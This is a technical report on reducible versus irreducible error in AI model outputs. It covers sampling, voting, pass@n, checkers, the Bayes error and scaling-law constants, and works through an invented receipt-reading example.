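# Reducible and irreducible error in AI model outputs: what more sampling can remove, what it cannot, and how to measure the difference

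## Failure rates, repeated sampling and an example in numbers

The *failure rate* of an AI system is the share of inputs on which its final output is wrong, under a stated rule for what counts as right. Part of that share is reducible, meaning that more computation per input or a better model would lower it. The rest is irreducible because the input leaves the answer open, so no system working from that input could do better. More computation costs money on every query and a new model has a large one-time cost, but neither lowers the irreducible part.

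### Why the same question gets different answers

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that takes in text (often with images) and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the system repeatedly picks a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, a process called *sampling*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, compare each step to rolling a die. In their simplified example, the vocabulary has four words and the text so far is "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. "All" is the most likely next word, but on average 56% of rolls produce a different one.

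A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly sampling favours the likely words. The network produces a raw score u for each token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(u/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, the four words have the probabilities just given. The most likely word's probability rises to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1. In the limit as τ approaches zero, the system always takes the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

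The probability that a model writes a given text is the product of the probabilities of the text's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Many current models write out some reasoning before answering, and different chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. The probability of the answer "18" is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end with that answer. A fixed model, question and settings determine a distribution over final answers, and each new run is one draw from it. "The model is right on this question with probability 0.9" means that the correct answer has probability 0.9 in this distribution.

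Setting the temperature to zero often doesn't remove all of this variation. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. They differed because the server added numbers in an order that depended on how many other users' requests it was processing at the same moment. Computers round when they add, so changing the order slightly changes the sum. After He rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests didn't affect the result, all 1,000 texts were identical.

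Running each question only once gives a noisy evaluation result. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators to run several trials per question and warns that setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation.

### Graders and answer keys

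Counting failures requires a *grader*, which is whatever determines which outputs are wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, sorts graders into code, models and people. Code can compare two strings or run a program against tests. It is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it is brittle. A second language model can judge free text against written criteria, but it costs more and its verdicts vary somewhat. Human experts are slow, but they are the usual standard for checking the other two.

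Many graders use an *answer key*, a list of reference answers prepared in advance, which can itself contain mistakes. An *admissible answer* is an output that the scoring rule accepts as correct for the input. An input may have several, since "1,200 dollars" and "$1,200.00" mean the same thing. The failure rate therefore depends on how strict the rule is, even when the system stays the same. Anthropic describes a grader that expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" as wrong. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a looser rule, accepting an answer if a sentence-comparison model rated it close enough to the reference, and repeated its experiments with other similarity thresholds. A failure rate is hard to interpret without its grading rule.

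### What to do with many samples

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the total on this receipt?" ten times and gives four different totals: 43.10 five times, 48.10 three times, and 46.10 and 43.70 once each.

It could take a *plurality vote*, which returns the most frequent answer, here 43.10. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for models that reason in writing, calling it self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesised that correct chains of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. They sampled 40 outputs per question, discarded the reasoning and counted the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM-540B model answered 56.5% correctly with greedy decoding and 74.4% with the vote. The method needs no extra training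 or second model, but a program must be able to match and count the answers, which is easy for numbers and awkward for essays.

Many papers call the same procedure "majority vote", though an answer can win without a majority. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small model at each of 500 competition maths problems. The right answer came up in more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the problems, but it was the most common answer on 45% of them. It could win without a majority because the wrong attempts were split among many different answers.

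The system could instead use a *checker*, a procedure that examines the samples and picks one. For the receipt, a short program could add up the item prices and keep whichever total matches. The same test suite can serve as a checker or a grader, but a checker has to work while the system is in use, when nobody has the answer key. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied this at scale in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs that come with tests, an open model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, and the tests to pick out a working one, it fixed 56%.

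Brown and colleagues separate two requirements for a good result, that at least one sample is correct and that the system identifies it. The usual measure of the first is *pass@n*, the share of questions on which at least one of n samples is correct. If each sample for a question is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then at least one of n samples is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.2, ten samples include a correct answer about 89% of the time. Pass@n is the accuracy a system would reach with a perfect checker, and perfect checkers are rare outside programming and formal mathematics.

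Elsewhere the checker is usually another model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the checker as a function that scores each question-response pair. It may be a reward model, which developers train to predict how good a response is, or a language model prompted to act as a judge. The system then returns the sample with the highest score. Such a scorer can do much better than the vote. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, the scorer in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) cut the selection error from 24.7% under the vote to 3.1%. Scorers also accept some wrong answers. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), these false acceptances have little effect when there are few samples to choose from but cap accuracy when there are many.

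The system can also return several answers instead of choosing one. Such a *candidate set* counts as right if it contains an admissible answer. For the receipt, the set might be 43.10 and 48.10. Li and colleagues drew 20 samples per question, scored each for reliability and returned those above a threshold. They used questions with known answers to set the threshold, so that sets would fail to contain an admissible answer no more often than a *target risk level*, written α, which the user chooses. If none of the 20 samples is admissible, no threshold can produce a correct set. This report calls that event *sampling failure*. The person who receives a set still has to choose among its members, and a set of every conceivable amount would always be right but useless. Li and colleagues therefore report the average size of their sets alongside the failure rate.

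These choices change the number an evaluator reports, even when the samples stay the same. If the true total on the receipt is 48.10, a single draw is wrong seven times in ten, and the vote is wrong. The adding-up program gives the right total, the two-member candidate set contains it, and the pass@10 result is a success. The International Network asks evaluators to state how they combined the trials on each question, since the mean, the vote and pass@n measure different things.

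### What can be removed, and by what

The main question below is how much of a system's failure rate would disappear if the same model drew more samples, how much would take a better model to remove, and how much would remain for any system. The part that would remain for any system is the *floor*, which statisticians call the Bayes error when the system gives single answers. It can be far below the *plateau*, the failure rate that a particular model approaches as the number of samples grows without limit. Evaluators see only outputs and grades, so a second question is how to estimate the floor and the plateau from them. A third is what users can do if their target risk level α is below the floor.

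In an invented example, an assistant answers 1,000 questions about photographed documents such as receipts, forms and letters, giving one answer to each. The grader marks each answer against an answer key with no errors. The questions fall into four groups, but the assistant's input doesn't include group labels.

Group A has 700 questions, each with a sharp photograph and only one meaning. Each draw is right with probability 0.9, and the errors vary from draw to draw. One draw might contain a wrong digit, and another might contain the value from the wrong line of the form.

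Group B has 150 questions, and everything a careful reader would need to answer them is also clearly visible. But the model has a fault. For example, it might mistake the subtotal for the total whenever a form has a certain layout. Each draw is right with probability 0.3, gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6, and gives some other wrong answer with probability 0.1.

In each of the 100 questions in Group C, a thumb or a fold in the paper hides part of a digit. The visible part fits two values, say 3 and 8, and each is the true one in half of such documents. The model also gives each value half of the time, so a draw is correct with probability 0.5 whichever digit is hidden. The answer key contains the true digit because the test's makers had the original document.

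Group D has 50 questions, each with two readings. For example, "How much was the bill?" could mean the amount before the tip or after it. Of the people who ask, 70% mean the first reading and 30% mean the second, and nothing in the photograph or the wording shows which one the asker means. The model always answers the first reading. The grader marks each answer by what the asker meant, so the model is right on 35 of the questions and wrong on 15.

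| Group | Questions | Chance that one draw is wrong | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, scattered errors | 700 | 0.1 | 70 |
| B: clear, one dominant wrong answer | 150 | 0.7 | 105 |
| C: covered digit | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| D: two readings | 50 | 0.3 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.24 | 240 |

With one draw per question, the expected number of failures is 70 + 105 + 50 + 15 = 240, a failure rate of 24.0%. The count will vary a little from run to run. If the draws are independent, its variance is 700 × 0.09 + 150 × 0.21 + 100 × 0.25 = 119.5. Group D adds no variance because the model's answers there never change. The standard deviation is about 11, so about 95% of runs will have between 218 and 262 failures.

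The average hides how unevenly the failures are distributed. Group B makes up 15% of the questions but produces 44% of the failures. The model does best in Group A, but that group is so large that it still contributes more failures than C and D combined. Consistency across draws also doesn't show whether an answer is correct. In Group D, the model gives the same answer on every draw, as it would on a question it had completely mastered, yet 15 people still get the wrong amount.

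Suppose the firm running the assistant wants no more than 50 failures in 1,000. The grader's log has about 240 lines marked wrong, with no note of which group each came from. The firm therefore can't tell from the log which failures it could remove by drawing more samples, which it could remove only with a better model, and which would take a second photograph or a question back to the person who asked.

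## The lowest failure rate any system can reach on a given input

In the invented example, any system that received the same photographs and questions and had to give one answer to each would have at least 65 expected failures, compared with the assistant's 240. This minimum follows from the *Bayes error*, the lowest expected failure rate any system can reach when it gives a single answer to each input.

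### The Bayes error

Let x be an input, y a possible answer, and P(y | x) the probability that y is the right answer when the input is x. For a half-covered digit in Group C, P(y | x) is 0.5 for each of the two values that fit. The Bayes error is

β = E[1 − max over y of P(y | x)],

where E stands for the average over inputs. To compute it, take the probability of the most likely answer to each input, subtract it from 1, and average the results.

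No rule that uses only x can have an average failure rate below β. Suppose a system returns answer y with probability q(y | x). Any random numbers it uses are unrelated to the right answer, so it is right on input x with probability Σ q(y | x) P(y | x), summed over the possible answers. Since the q(y | x) add up to 1, this sum is a weighted average of the P(y | x) and is at most max P(y | x). The system therefore fails on x with probability at least 1 − max P(y | x), and averaging this bound over inputs gives β. A system that always returns the most probable answer reaches β exactly.

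Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, state the same result and add that one can rarely compute this minimum directly. Nobody knows P(y | x) in practice, so evaluators must estimate the floor from labels, which a later section covers. In the invented example, the probabilities are given. The photograph and the wording determine the answer in Groups A and B, so those 850 questions add nothing to the floor. Group C adds 100 × 0.5 = 50 failures, and Group D, with its two readings, adds 50 × 0.3 = 15. The Bayes error is therefore 65 in 1,000, or 6.5%, and the other 175 expected failures are reducible.

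The proof covers a system that draws a million samples, votes on them and runs a checker, provided the system computes everything from x and random numbers. The proof doesn't cover pass@n, because the evaluator uses the answer key to see whether any sample is right. In Group C, ten draws include the true digit 99.9% of the time, but no system can pick it out more than half the time.

On Groups C and D the assistant is already at the floor. Choosing at random in Group C doesn't raise its failure rate, because the two digits are equally likely. In Group D it always gives the likelier reading. If it instead gave the two readings in their true proportions, 70% and 30%, it would be wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which means 21 failures instead of 15. A model can therefore have exactly the right probabilities and still miss the floor if it answers with a single random draw.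 Sason and Verdú cite a bound by Cover and Hart on the error rate of such a draw. With M possible answers and a floor of β, the rate is at most β(2 − Mβ/(M − 1)), which is less than twice the floor. For Group D the bound is 0.3 × (2 − 0.6) = 0.42, which equals the rate calculated above.

Every question in the invented example is either clear or a choice between two answers. Real inputs often give weaker evidence, but the floor is calculated the same way. In one of Sason and Verdú's examples, a hidden value is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and an observer sees a noisy signal that also has three possible values. Without the signal, any guess is wrong two times in three. With it, the best rule is to guess the most likely hidden value for each signal. Those guesses are right in 8, 9 and 7 cases out of 45 for the three signals, or 24 in total, so the floor is 21/45, or 46.7%.

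Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define the Bayes error as the lowest error over all measurable functions, which in practice means any rule from inputs to answers, however complicated. With two classes, it equals the probability of the less likely class, averaged over inputs. They expect it to be low for everyday images and higher for medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the right label. As an example of low error, they cite a system with 0.21% test error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

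A question can have a floor of zero and still be hard. A 2,000-digit number determines its prime factors, so the Bayes error of "factor this number" is zero even if no computer could factor it. "When was this minor poet born?" also has a floor of zero if the poet is identified and the date is on record, whether or not a given model has learned it. Failures from ignorance are reducible, though they can be hard to tell apart from failures caused by an open question.

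### Conditional entropy and Fano's inequality

Much of the theory of these limits uses *conditional entropy*, which measures how much uncertainty about the answer Y remains once the input X is known:

H(Y | X) = E[Σ P(y | x) log₂(1/P(y | x))].

Conditional entropy is measured in bits. If a digit is equally likely to be 3 or 8, its conditional entropy is 1 bit and the best guess is wrong with probability 0.5. If a thumb covers the whole digit and all ten values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits and the best guess is wrong with probability 0.9.

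*Fano's inequality* links the two quantities. If there are M possible answers and the best rule errs with probability ε, then

H(Y | X) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(M − 1),

where h(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. The proof in *Quantum information theory* introduces a variable that records whether the guess was wrong. Imagine describing the right answer to someone who already has the guess. Telling them whether it is wrong takes at most h(ε) bits on average. In the fraction ε of cases where it is, picking out the right answer from the other M − 1 takes at most log₂(M − 1) more. The whole description must take at least H(Y | X) bits, since that is how much uncertainty there was, so a large conditional entropy forces a large error.

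For the digit with two candidates, the inequality becomes 1 ≤ h(ε), which only ε = 0.5 satisfies. For the fully hidden digit, the right-hand side at ε = 0.9 is 0.47 + 0.9 × 3.17 = 3.32, which again equals the digit's entropy. Sason and Verdú show that the two sides are equal exactly when the best guess has the same probability of being right on every input and the wrong answers are all equally likely.

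Outside those conditions, the same entropy can occur with very different error rates. Suppose an amount is 43.10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise equally likely to be any of 40 other amounts. Its entropy is 0.47 + 0.1 × 5.32 = 1.00 bits, the same as for the half-covered digit, but the best guess is wrong 10% of the time instead of 50%.

The minimum error is also at most half the conditional entropy in bits, a result that Sason and Verdú trace to several earlier papers. The assistant's 1,000 questions have an average conditional entropy of (100 × 1 + 50 × 0.88)/1,000 = 0.144 bits, so the minimum error is at most 7.2%. If each question has 1,000 conceivable answers, Fano's inequality implies that it is at least 0.8%. The true value of 6.5% is near the top of this wide range, but the entropy alone doesn't determine it.

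### Majumdar's reliability ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a limit on language models from these quantities. A task consists of an input X, a target output Y and a *latent context* C, meaning information that bears on the output but is missing from the input. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the number of bits by which the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Majumdar then defines the *reliability ceiling* as

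R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

the share of the output's entropy that the input resolves. It is 1 when the input settles the output and 0 when the input is irrelevant.

The argument that no model can exceed the ceiling uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A model turns the input X into an internal representation T, and T into an output Ŷ, without access to C. Each step can lose information about Y but cannot add any, so I(Ŷ;Y) ≤ I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Dividing by H(Y) shows that I(Ŷ;Y)/H(Y), which Majumdar calls reliability, is at most R*. This holds for models of any architecture and size.

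Majumdar also divides the gap below perfect reliability, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from context that someone could supply, such as a relevant codebase or a fact in a database. The subjective gap comes from context with no fixed value, because the right output depends on the reader or the cultural moment. Majumdar's examples are creative writing, open-ended advice and rhetoric tied to a particular culture. Retrieving documents, running tools or adding examples to the prompt can raise the ceiling, but by no more than the resolvable gap. In the receipt example, the whole gap is resolvable, since a second photograph would show the digit and the asker knows which amount they meant.

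The same algebra works for any division of C, so it doesn't determine which parts are suppliable and which are indeterminate. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as suppliable and aesthetic judgement as indeterminate. But if a story has one intended reader and the system can ask what that reader likes, some of the aesthetic judgement becomes suppliable. Majumdar also includes missing world knowledge in the latent context, so an obscure date counts as uncertainty left by the input. Under the definition above, if the question picks out a single date, the Bayes error is zero and any error comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

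R* can be far from a system's success rate. Suppose 1% of the parcels in a warehouse are damaged, and a system must identify them using only randomly assigned tracking numbers. The numbers are independent of the damage, so I(X;Y) = 0 and R* = 0. Yet a system that always answers "undamaged" is right 99% of the time, in line with Sason and Verdú's result that the best guess without any observation fails with probability 1 minus the probability of the most common value. This doesn't contradict Majumdar's theorem, because the theorem limits information rather than the error rate, and a constant answer gives no information about which parcels are damaged.

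R* can also be higher than the best possible success rate. Suppose all ten digits are equally common and the visible strokes narrow each digit to two equally likely candidates. The strokes then provide 2.32 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the digit, so R* is 0.70, but no system can be right more than half of the time.

Majumdar does give a separate bound on the probability of failure, in the style of Fano's inequality. For an output of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V,

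failure probability ≥ (H(Y) − log₂(2N)) / (L log₂ V) − R*,

where N is the largest number of reference answers that one output can match at once. Under exact matching N is 1. For the fully hidden digit, a single token with ten values, the bound is (3.32 − 1)/3.32 − 0 = 0.70, a valid but loose limit on the true 0.9. For the half-covered digit it comes to zero and for the parcels it is negative, so it rules out nothing in either case. Majumdar notes that it is trivial for nearly deterministic tasks.

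Majumdar plots the best scores on public benchmarks as evidence that ceilings differ between tasks. The leading models cluster well below the maximum score on most writing benchmarks, while the top scores on saturated maths benchmarks are nearly perfect. That pattern fits the theory, but a fault shared by all the leading models, like the assistant's in Group B, would also make their scores cluster below the maximum. Majumdar acknowledges that R* isn't directly observable and that estimating it from finite data is an open problem.

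### How the floor depends on the input and the answer format

Error is irreducible only relative to a particular input. Extra information can lower the Bayes error but never raise it, because a system can ignore the information. If the assistant's users retook every photo of a half-covered digit to show the whole digit, the lowest achievable number of failures would fall from 65 to 15. If the assistant instead asked "Before or after the tip?" whenever the wording left that unclear, and users answered truthfully, the number would fall to 50, and doing both would bring it to zero.

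Removing information from an input can raise the error floor. CIFAR-10 is a well-known test of whether a system can name the object in a picture. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* that its makers searched the web for each class name, then shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. A later project, CIFAR-10H, asked about 50 people per picture to label the shrunken versions. Ushio and colleagues point out that this was a harder task, which made the labels more uncertain. However, the disagreement among people is not the same as the floor, because a neural network had a lower error on the original labels than the floor estimated from those people's votes. The pixels therefore contained more information than people had used.

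The floor also depends on which outputs the grader accepts. When a grader accepts several outputs for one input, the relevant probability is the chance that y is among them. If the grader in the example accepted either reading of "How much was the bill?", the floor would drop to 5.0% with no change to the photographs, questions or model, but people who wanted the other amount would still get the wrong one.

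A system that can return up to k answers fails least often when it returns the k most probable ones. Its lowest possible failure rate is then the average total probability of the answers left out. Two answers are enough for every question in the example, so the lowest rate for sets of two is zero. For a fully hidden digit, a set of two misses 80% of the time and a set of five misses 50%. Sason and Verdú give a version of Fano's inequality for such sets that is exact in this case.

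If a system can refuse and refusals don't count as failures, it can reach a failure rate of zero by refusing everything, so the floor means little without the *share answered*, the fraction of inputs on which the system gives an answer. The best policy is to start by refusing the inputs whose most probable answer has the lowest probability. An ideal system that refused the 100 questions in Group C would answer 90% of the questions and get 15 wrong. If it also refused Group D, it would answer 85% and get none wrong. A later section discusses the downside for the people it turned away.

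| What the system receives and may return | Fewest possible failures in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| Original input, one answer | 65 |
| Original input plus a second photograph of covered digits, one answer | 15 |
| Original input plus the asker's clarification, one answer | 50 |
| Both additions, one answer | 0 |
| Original input, up to two answers | 0 |
| Original input, one answer, 100 refusals | 15 |

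### The constant term in scaling laws

AI researchers also use "irreducible" for a constant in *neural scaling laws*, formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data or computation. The loss measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability q to the token that came next, its loss on that token is ln(1/q) nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) describes the expected loss as the sum of the entropy of the next word and an excess due to the model's errors. The entropy is above zero because a human writer could have continued in several ways. If the four probabilities given earlier for the word after "So long and thanks for" were correct, a perfect model would still have an average loss of 1.21 nats at that point.

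Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), fitted the loss with pure power laws, which fall towards zero as models grow. They saw no levelling off in their data but wrote that it had to come eventually, since natural language has non-zero entropy. Their predictions also contradicted each other at large scale, where the loss predicted from computation fell below what the amount of data would allow. The two curves crossed at about 1.7 nats per token, which they conjectured might be a rough estimate of the entropy of language, though they called the numbers highly uncertain. They also imagined appending random tokens to every training text. This would raise the loss by a fixed amount that no model could remove, so the distance from that noise floor would be the more meaningful measure of progress.

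*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) adds a constant to the formula for loss: L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α, where x is model size, data or computation. The paper calls L∞ the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss. It interprets L∞ as the entropy of the data, assuming that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the data's distribution exactly. For images, the fitted L∞ was 3.12 nats per token at 8 × 8 pixels, 2.64 at 16 × 16 and 2.20 at 32 × 32. Because larger images have more tokens, the irreducible loss per image for the same photographs rises from about 600 nats at the lowest resolution to about 6,800 at the highest. Henighan and colleagues wrote that they could not yet obtain a meaningful estimate for language.

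Hoffmann and colleagues supplied one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). With N parameters and D training tokens, their fit was

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes the constant as the Bayes risk of next-token prediction, or the "entropy of natural text". For the paper's own model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms add up to 0.25 nats. The constant is 1.69 nats, or 87% of the predicted loss of 1.94 nats. The closeness of this constant to the earlier 1.7 means little, because both figures are per token and depend on how each team divided text into tokens.

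The constant is an extrapolation to models nobody has trained, and it is sensitive to the choice of formula. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six models with and without the constant, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. For program code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) obtained a substantial constant from the Chinchilla formula and one near zero from another. That paper favours the near-zero value, arguing that a long enough stretch of code occurs only once and therefore has only one continuation. This argument describes the collected files better than the choices programmers made when writing them, because a programmer could have continued a unique stretch of code differently.

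More context can also lower the floor on next-token loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how uncertainty about the next token shrinks as a model sees more of the preceding text, and found that different kinds of model converged on the same curve, which suggests that the curve is a property of the text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a working estimate of 0.593 bits per byte for the floor with 512 bytes of context. The best released model it used for comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If the estimate is right, only about 7% of that model's loss is reducible.

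### Why a floor on loss is not a floor on failures

Such a model may still have many reducible failures, because most of the entropy of text comes from choices of wording, which a grader may not care about. Suppose people state the total on a clear receipt in eight equally common ways, from "$43.10" to "The total comes to 43 dollars and 10 cents". No model can reduce the uncertainty about which wording a person will use below 3 bits, but if the grader accepts all eight, the task has a Bayes error of zero. Majumdar makes the same distinction for code, where many different programs pass the same tests.

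The lowest possible failure rate can also be high when the average uncertainty per token is low. In a form of 1,000 tokens, one digit that is equally likely to be 3 or 8 adds only 0.001 bits to that average. If the user asks for that digit, even the best possible system fails half the time.

Henighan and colleagues took image generators of increasing size and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Classification error kept falling smoothly with size, even among models whose loss as generators had almost stopped improving. The last small reductions in loss evidently still mattered for recognising objects.

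Loss can nonetheless be a good guide to which models do better. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared training runs that differed in scale and in how they stretched a limited supply of data. Average accuracy across five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss alone. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that this correspondence holds as long as the training data stays the same. It also reports that attempts to predict task results directly from scale have a mixed record, and that one analysis found reliable trends in only 39% of tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes exceptions to the link between loss and performance, including models that have identical loss but differ substantially on tasks, and cases where translation quality gets worse while loss continues to fall.

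Even if accuracy were a perfectly smooth function of loss, the constant alone wouldn't give the lowest possible failure rate. We would still need to know the accuracy when the loss equals the entropy of the text. On a task where the input determines the answer, that entropy doesn't rule out an accuracy of 100%.

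## What repeated sampling removes and where it stops

The plateau that a model approaches with more samples depends on how the system turns the samples into one output, so different rules can give different plateaus for the same samples. The limits below assume that the model, prompt and sampling settings are fixed and that the samples for each question are independent.

### Pass@n and the questions a model never solves

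If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the probability that all n draws are wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. As n grows, this shrinks to zero if p is above zero but stays at 1 if p is zero. Over a whole test, pass@n therefore rises towards 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of questions for which p is zero.

The rise can be slow because questions differ in difficulty. If p were 0.5 on every question, ten draws would all miss on only 0.1% of them. If p were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average would still be 0.5, but the average of (1 − p)ⁿ would be 1/(n + 1), so ten draws would all miss on 9.1% of the questions. The first few draws solve the easy questions, leaving those the model rarely gets right.

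An even spread is one case of the Beta distribution, a two-parameter family whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). For this family, Bay and Yearick show that the share of questions still unsolved after many draws is approximately

[Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × n^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. This is a power law. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/a) times as many draws, which is twice as many for a = 1 and 16 times as many for a = 0.25. A small a means that many questions have p close to zero. Bay and Yearick credit this explanation to earlier papers by Schaeffer, Kazdan and their colleagues. It fits the logs of Brown and colleagues, in which pass@n kept climbing over four orders of magnitude.

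No finite number of samples can establish that π₀ is above zero. A question with no correct answer in 10,000 draws may still have a p of 0.0003, and another 10,000 draws would then very likely produce one. Pass@n also counts lucky guesses. On a four-option test, at least one of 16 random guesses is correct 99% of the time, so a high pass@16 is weak evidence of the model's ability.

The limit also depends on the prompt. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write 100 solutions to each problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. With the same prompt every time, the share of problems with at least one correct solution (pass@100) was 82.1%. It rose to 89.9% when they added varied problem-solving instructions to the prompt, but was 81.6% when they added nonsense text instead. They also prove that,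 under stated conditions, varying the prompt lowers the share of questions that stay unsolved however many samples are drawn. According to their analysis, the same variation may not help a majority vote, where the right answer has to be the most common one.

### The plurality vote and the modal answer

As n grows, the frequencies of the sampled answers approach the model's own probabilities, so the vote settles on the modal answer, which the model gives most often. The vote's accuracy on a question therefore tends to 1 if the modal answer is right and to 0 if it is wrong, even when 40% of the draws are correct. Over a test, the vote's accuracy tends to the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling.

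How quickly a question settles depends on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the two most common answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with M possible answers, a vote of n draws returns the modal answer with probability at least

1 − (M − 1) × e^(−nγ²/2).

With ten possible answers, 17 draws guarantee 95% certainty at a margin of 0.8. At a margin of 0.05, the guarantee requires about 4,200 draws, though real votes usually settle with fewer. At a margin of zero, as with the half-covered digits in Group C, chance decides the vote no matter how many draws there are.

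If each question has one right answer, voting can at most double the failure rate of a single draw in the limit of many samples. When the model's most likely answer is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most one half, so a single draw already fails at least half the time. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) generalises this to questions with up to ℓ correct answers, where the factor is ℓ + 1.

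The factor grows because correct answers can split the vote. Suppose a model gives each of three valid answers with probability 0.2 and one wrong answer with probability 0.4. A single draw is right 60% of the time, but the vote converges on the wrong answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) shows more generally that if a share ρ of the draws is divided equally among m valid answers and the rest go to one invalid answer, the invalid answer wins when m is greater than ρ/(1 − ρ). Anyone who counts votes on free text therefore needs to merge equivalent answers first, but merging doesn't help when the valid answers really differ, as with several programs that all pass the tests.

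Voting works better when the wrong answers are scattered than when they agree. A right answer with probability 0.4 loses to a single wrong answer with probability 0.6, but it beats six wrong answers with probability 0.1 each. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, proves that with three or more options, the chance that one draw is correct doesn't determine how accurate the vote will be. An evaluation log that records only "right" or "wrong" for each draw is therefore not enough to predict the vote's accuracy. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives the exact range of accuracies consistent with such a log. If 40% of a large pool of draws are correct, a five-draw vote can be anywhere from 32% to 71% accurate, depending on how the wrong answers are distributed.

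Even with two possible answers, accuracy over a test can rise and then fall as n grows, or fall and then rise. Liu constructs several populations of questions on which a single draw is right 75% of the time. In one, the model is right with probability 0.9 on 70% of the questions and 0.4 on the other 30%. Accuracy rises to 78.9% with five draws because the vote quickly corrects scattered errors on the easier questions. It then falls towards 70% as the vote slowly settles on the wrong answer to the harder ones. In another population, accuracy falls to 73.8% with five draws and then rises towards 79.2%.

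These examples contradict Bay and Yearick's claim that self-consistency cannot beat the share of questions with a correct modal answer. The vote's accuracy approaches that share as the number of draws grows, but a vote with few draws can exceed it, and sometimes a single draw does. Liu also shows that no finite set of vote sizes determines the limit for every possible population, because the model may be right just over or just under half the time on some questions. If it is right 51% of the time on a question with two possible answers, the vote needs nearly 7,000 draws to be right 95% of the time. If a test has many such questions, an accuracy curve that looks flat at 50 draws can still move.

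### Scorers fall between the vote and pass@n

As n grows, the samples come to include every answer the model can produce, so a scorer's accuracy depends on whether the answer it rates highest is right. A perfect scorer reaches the limit of pass@n. According to Bay and Yearick, a scorer that rates answers only by how common they are reaches the limit of the vote, and real reward models fall between the two. This is usual but not guaranteed, since a scorer that systematically rated wrong answers above right ones would do worse than the vote.

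*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77 points over five problems with one answer to each. It scored 93 when it generated 15 programs per problem and picked the one it judged best, and 185 when the pick was based on test results instead. The model had written the better programs but couldn't recognise most of them.

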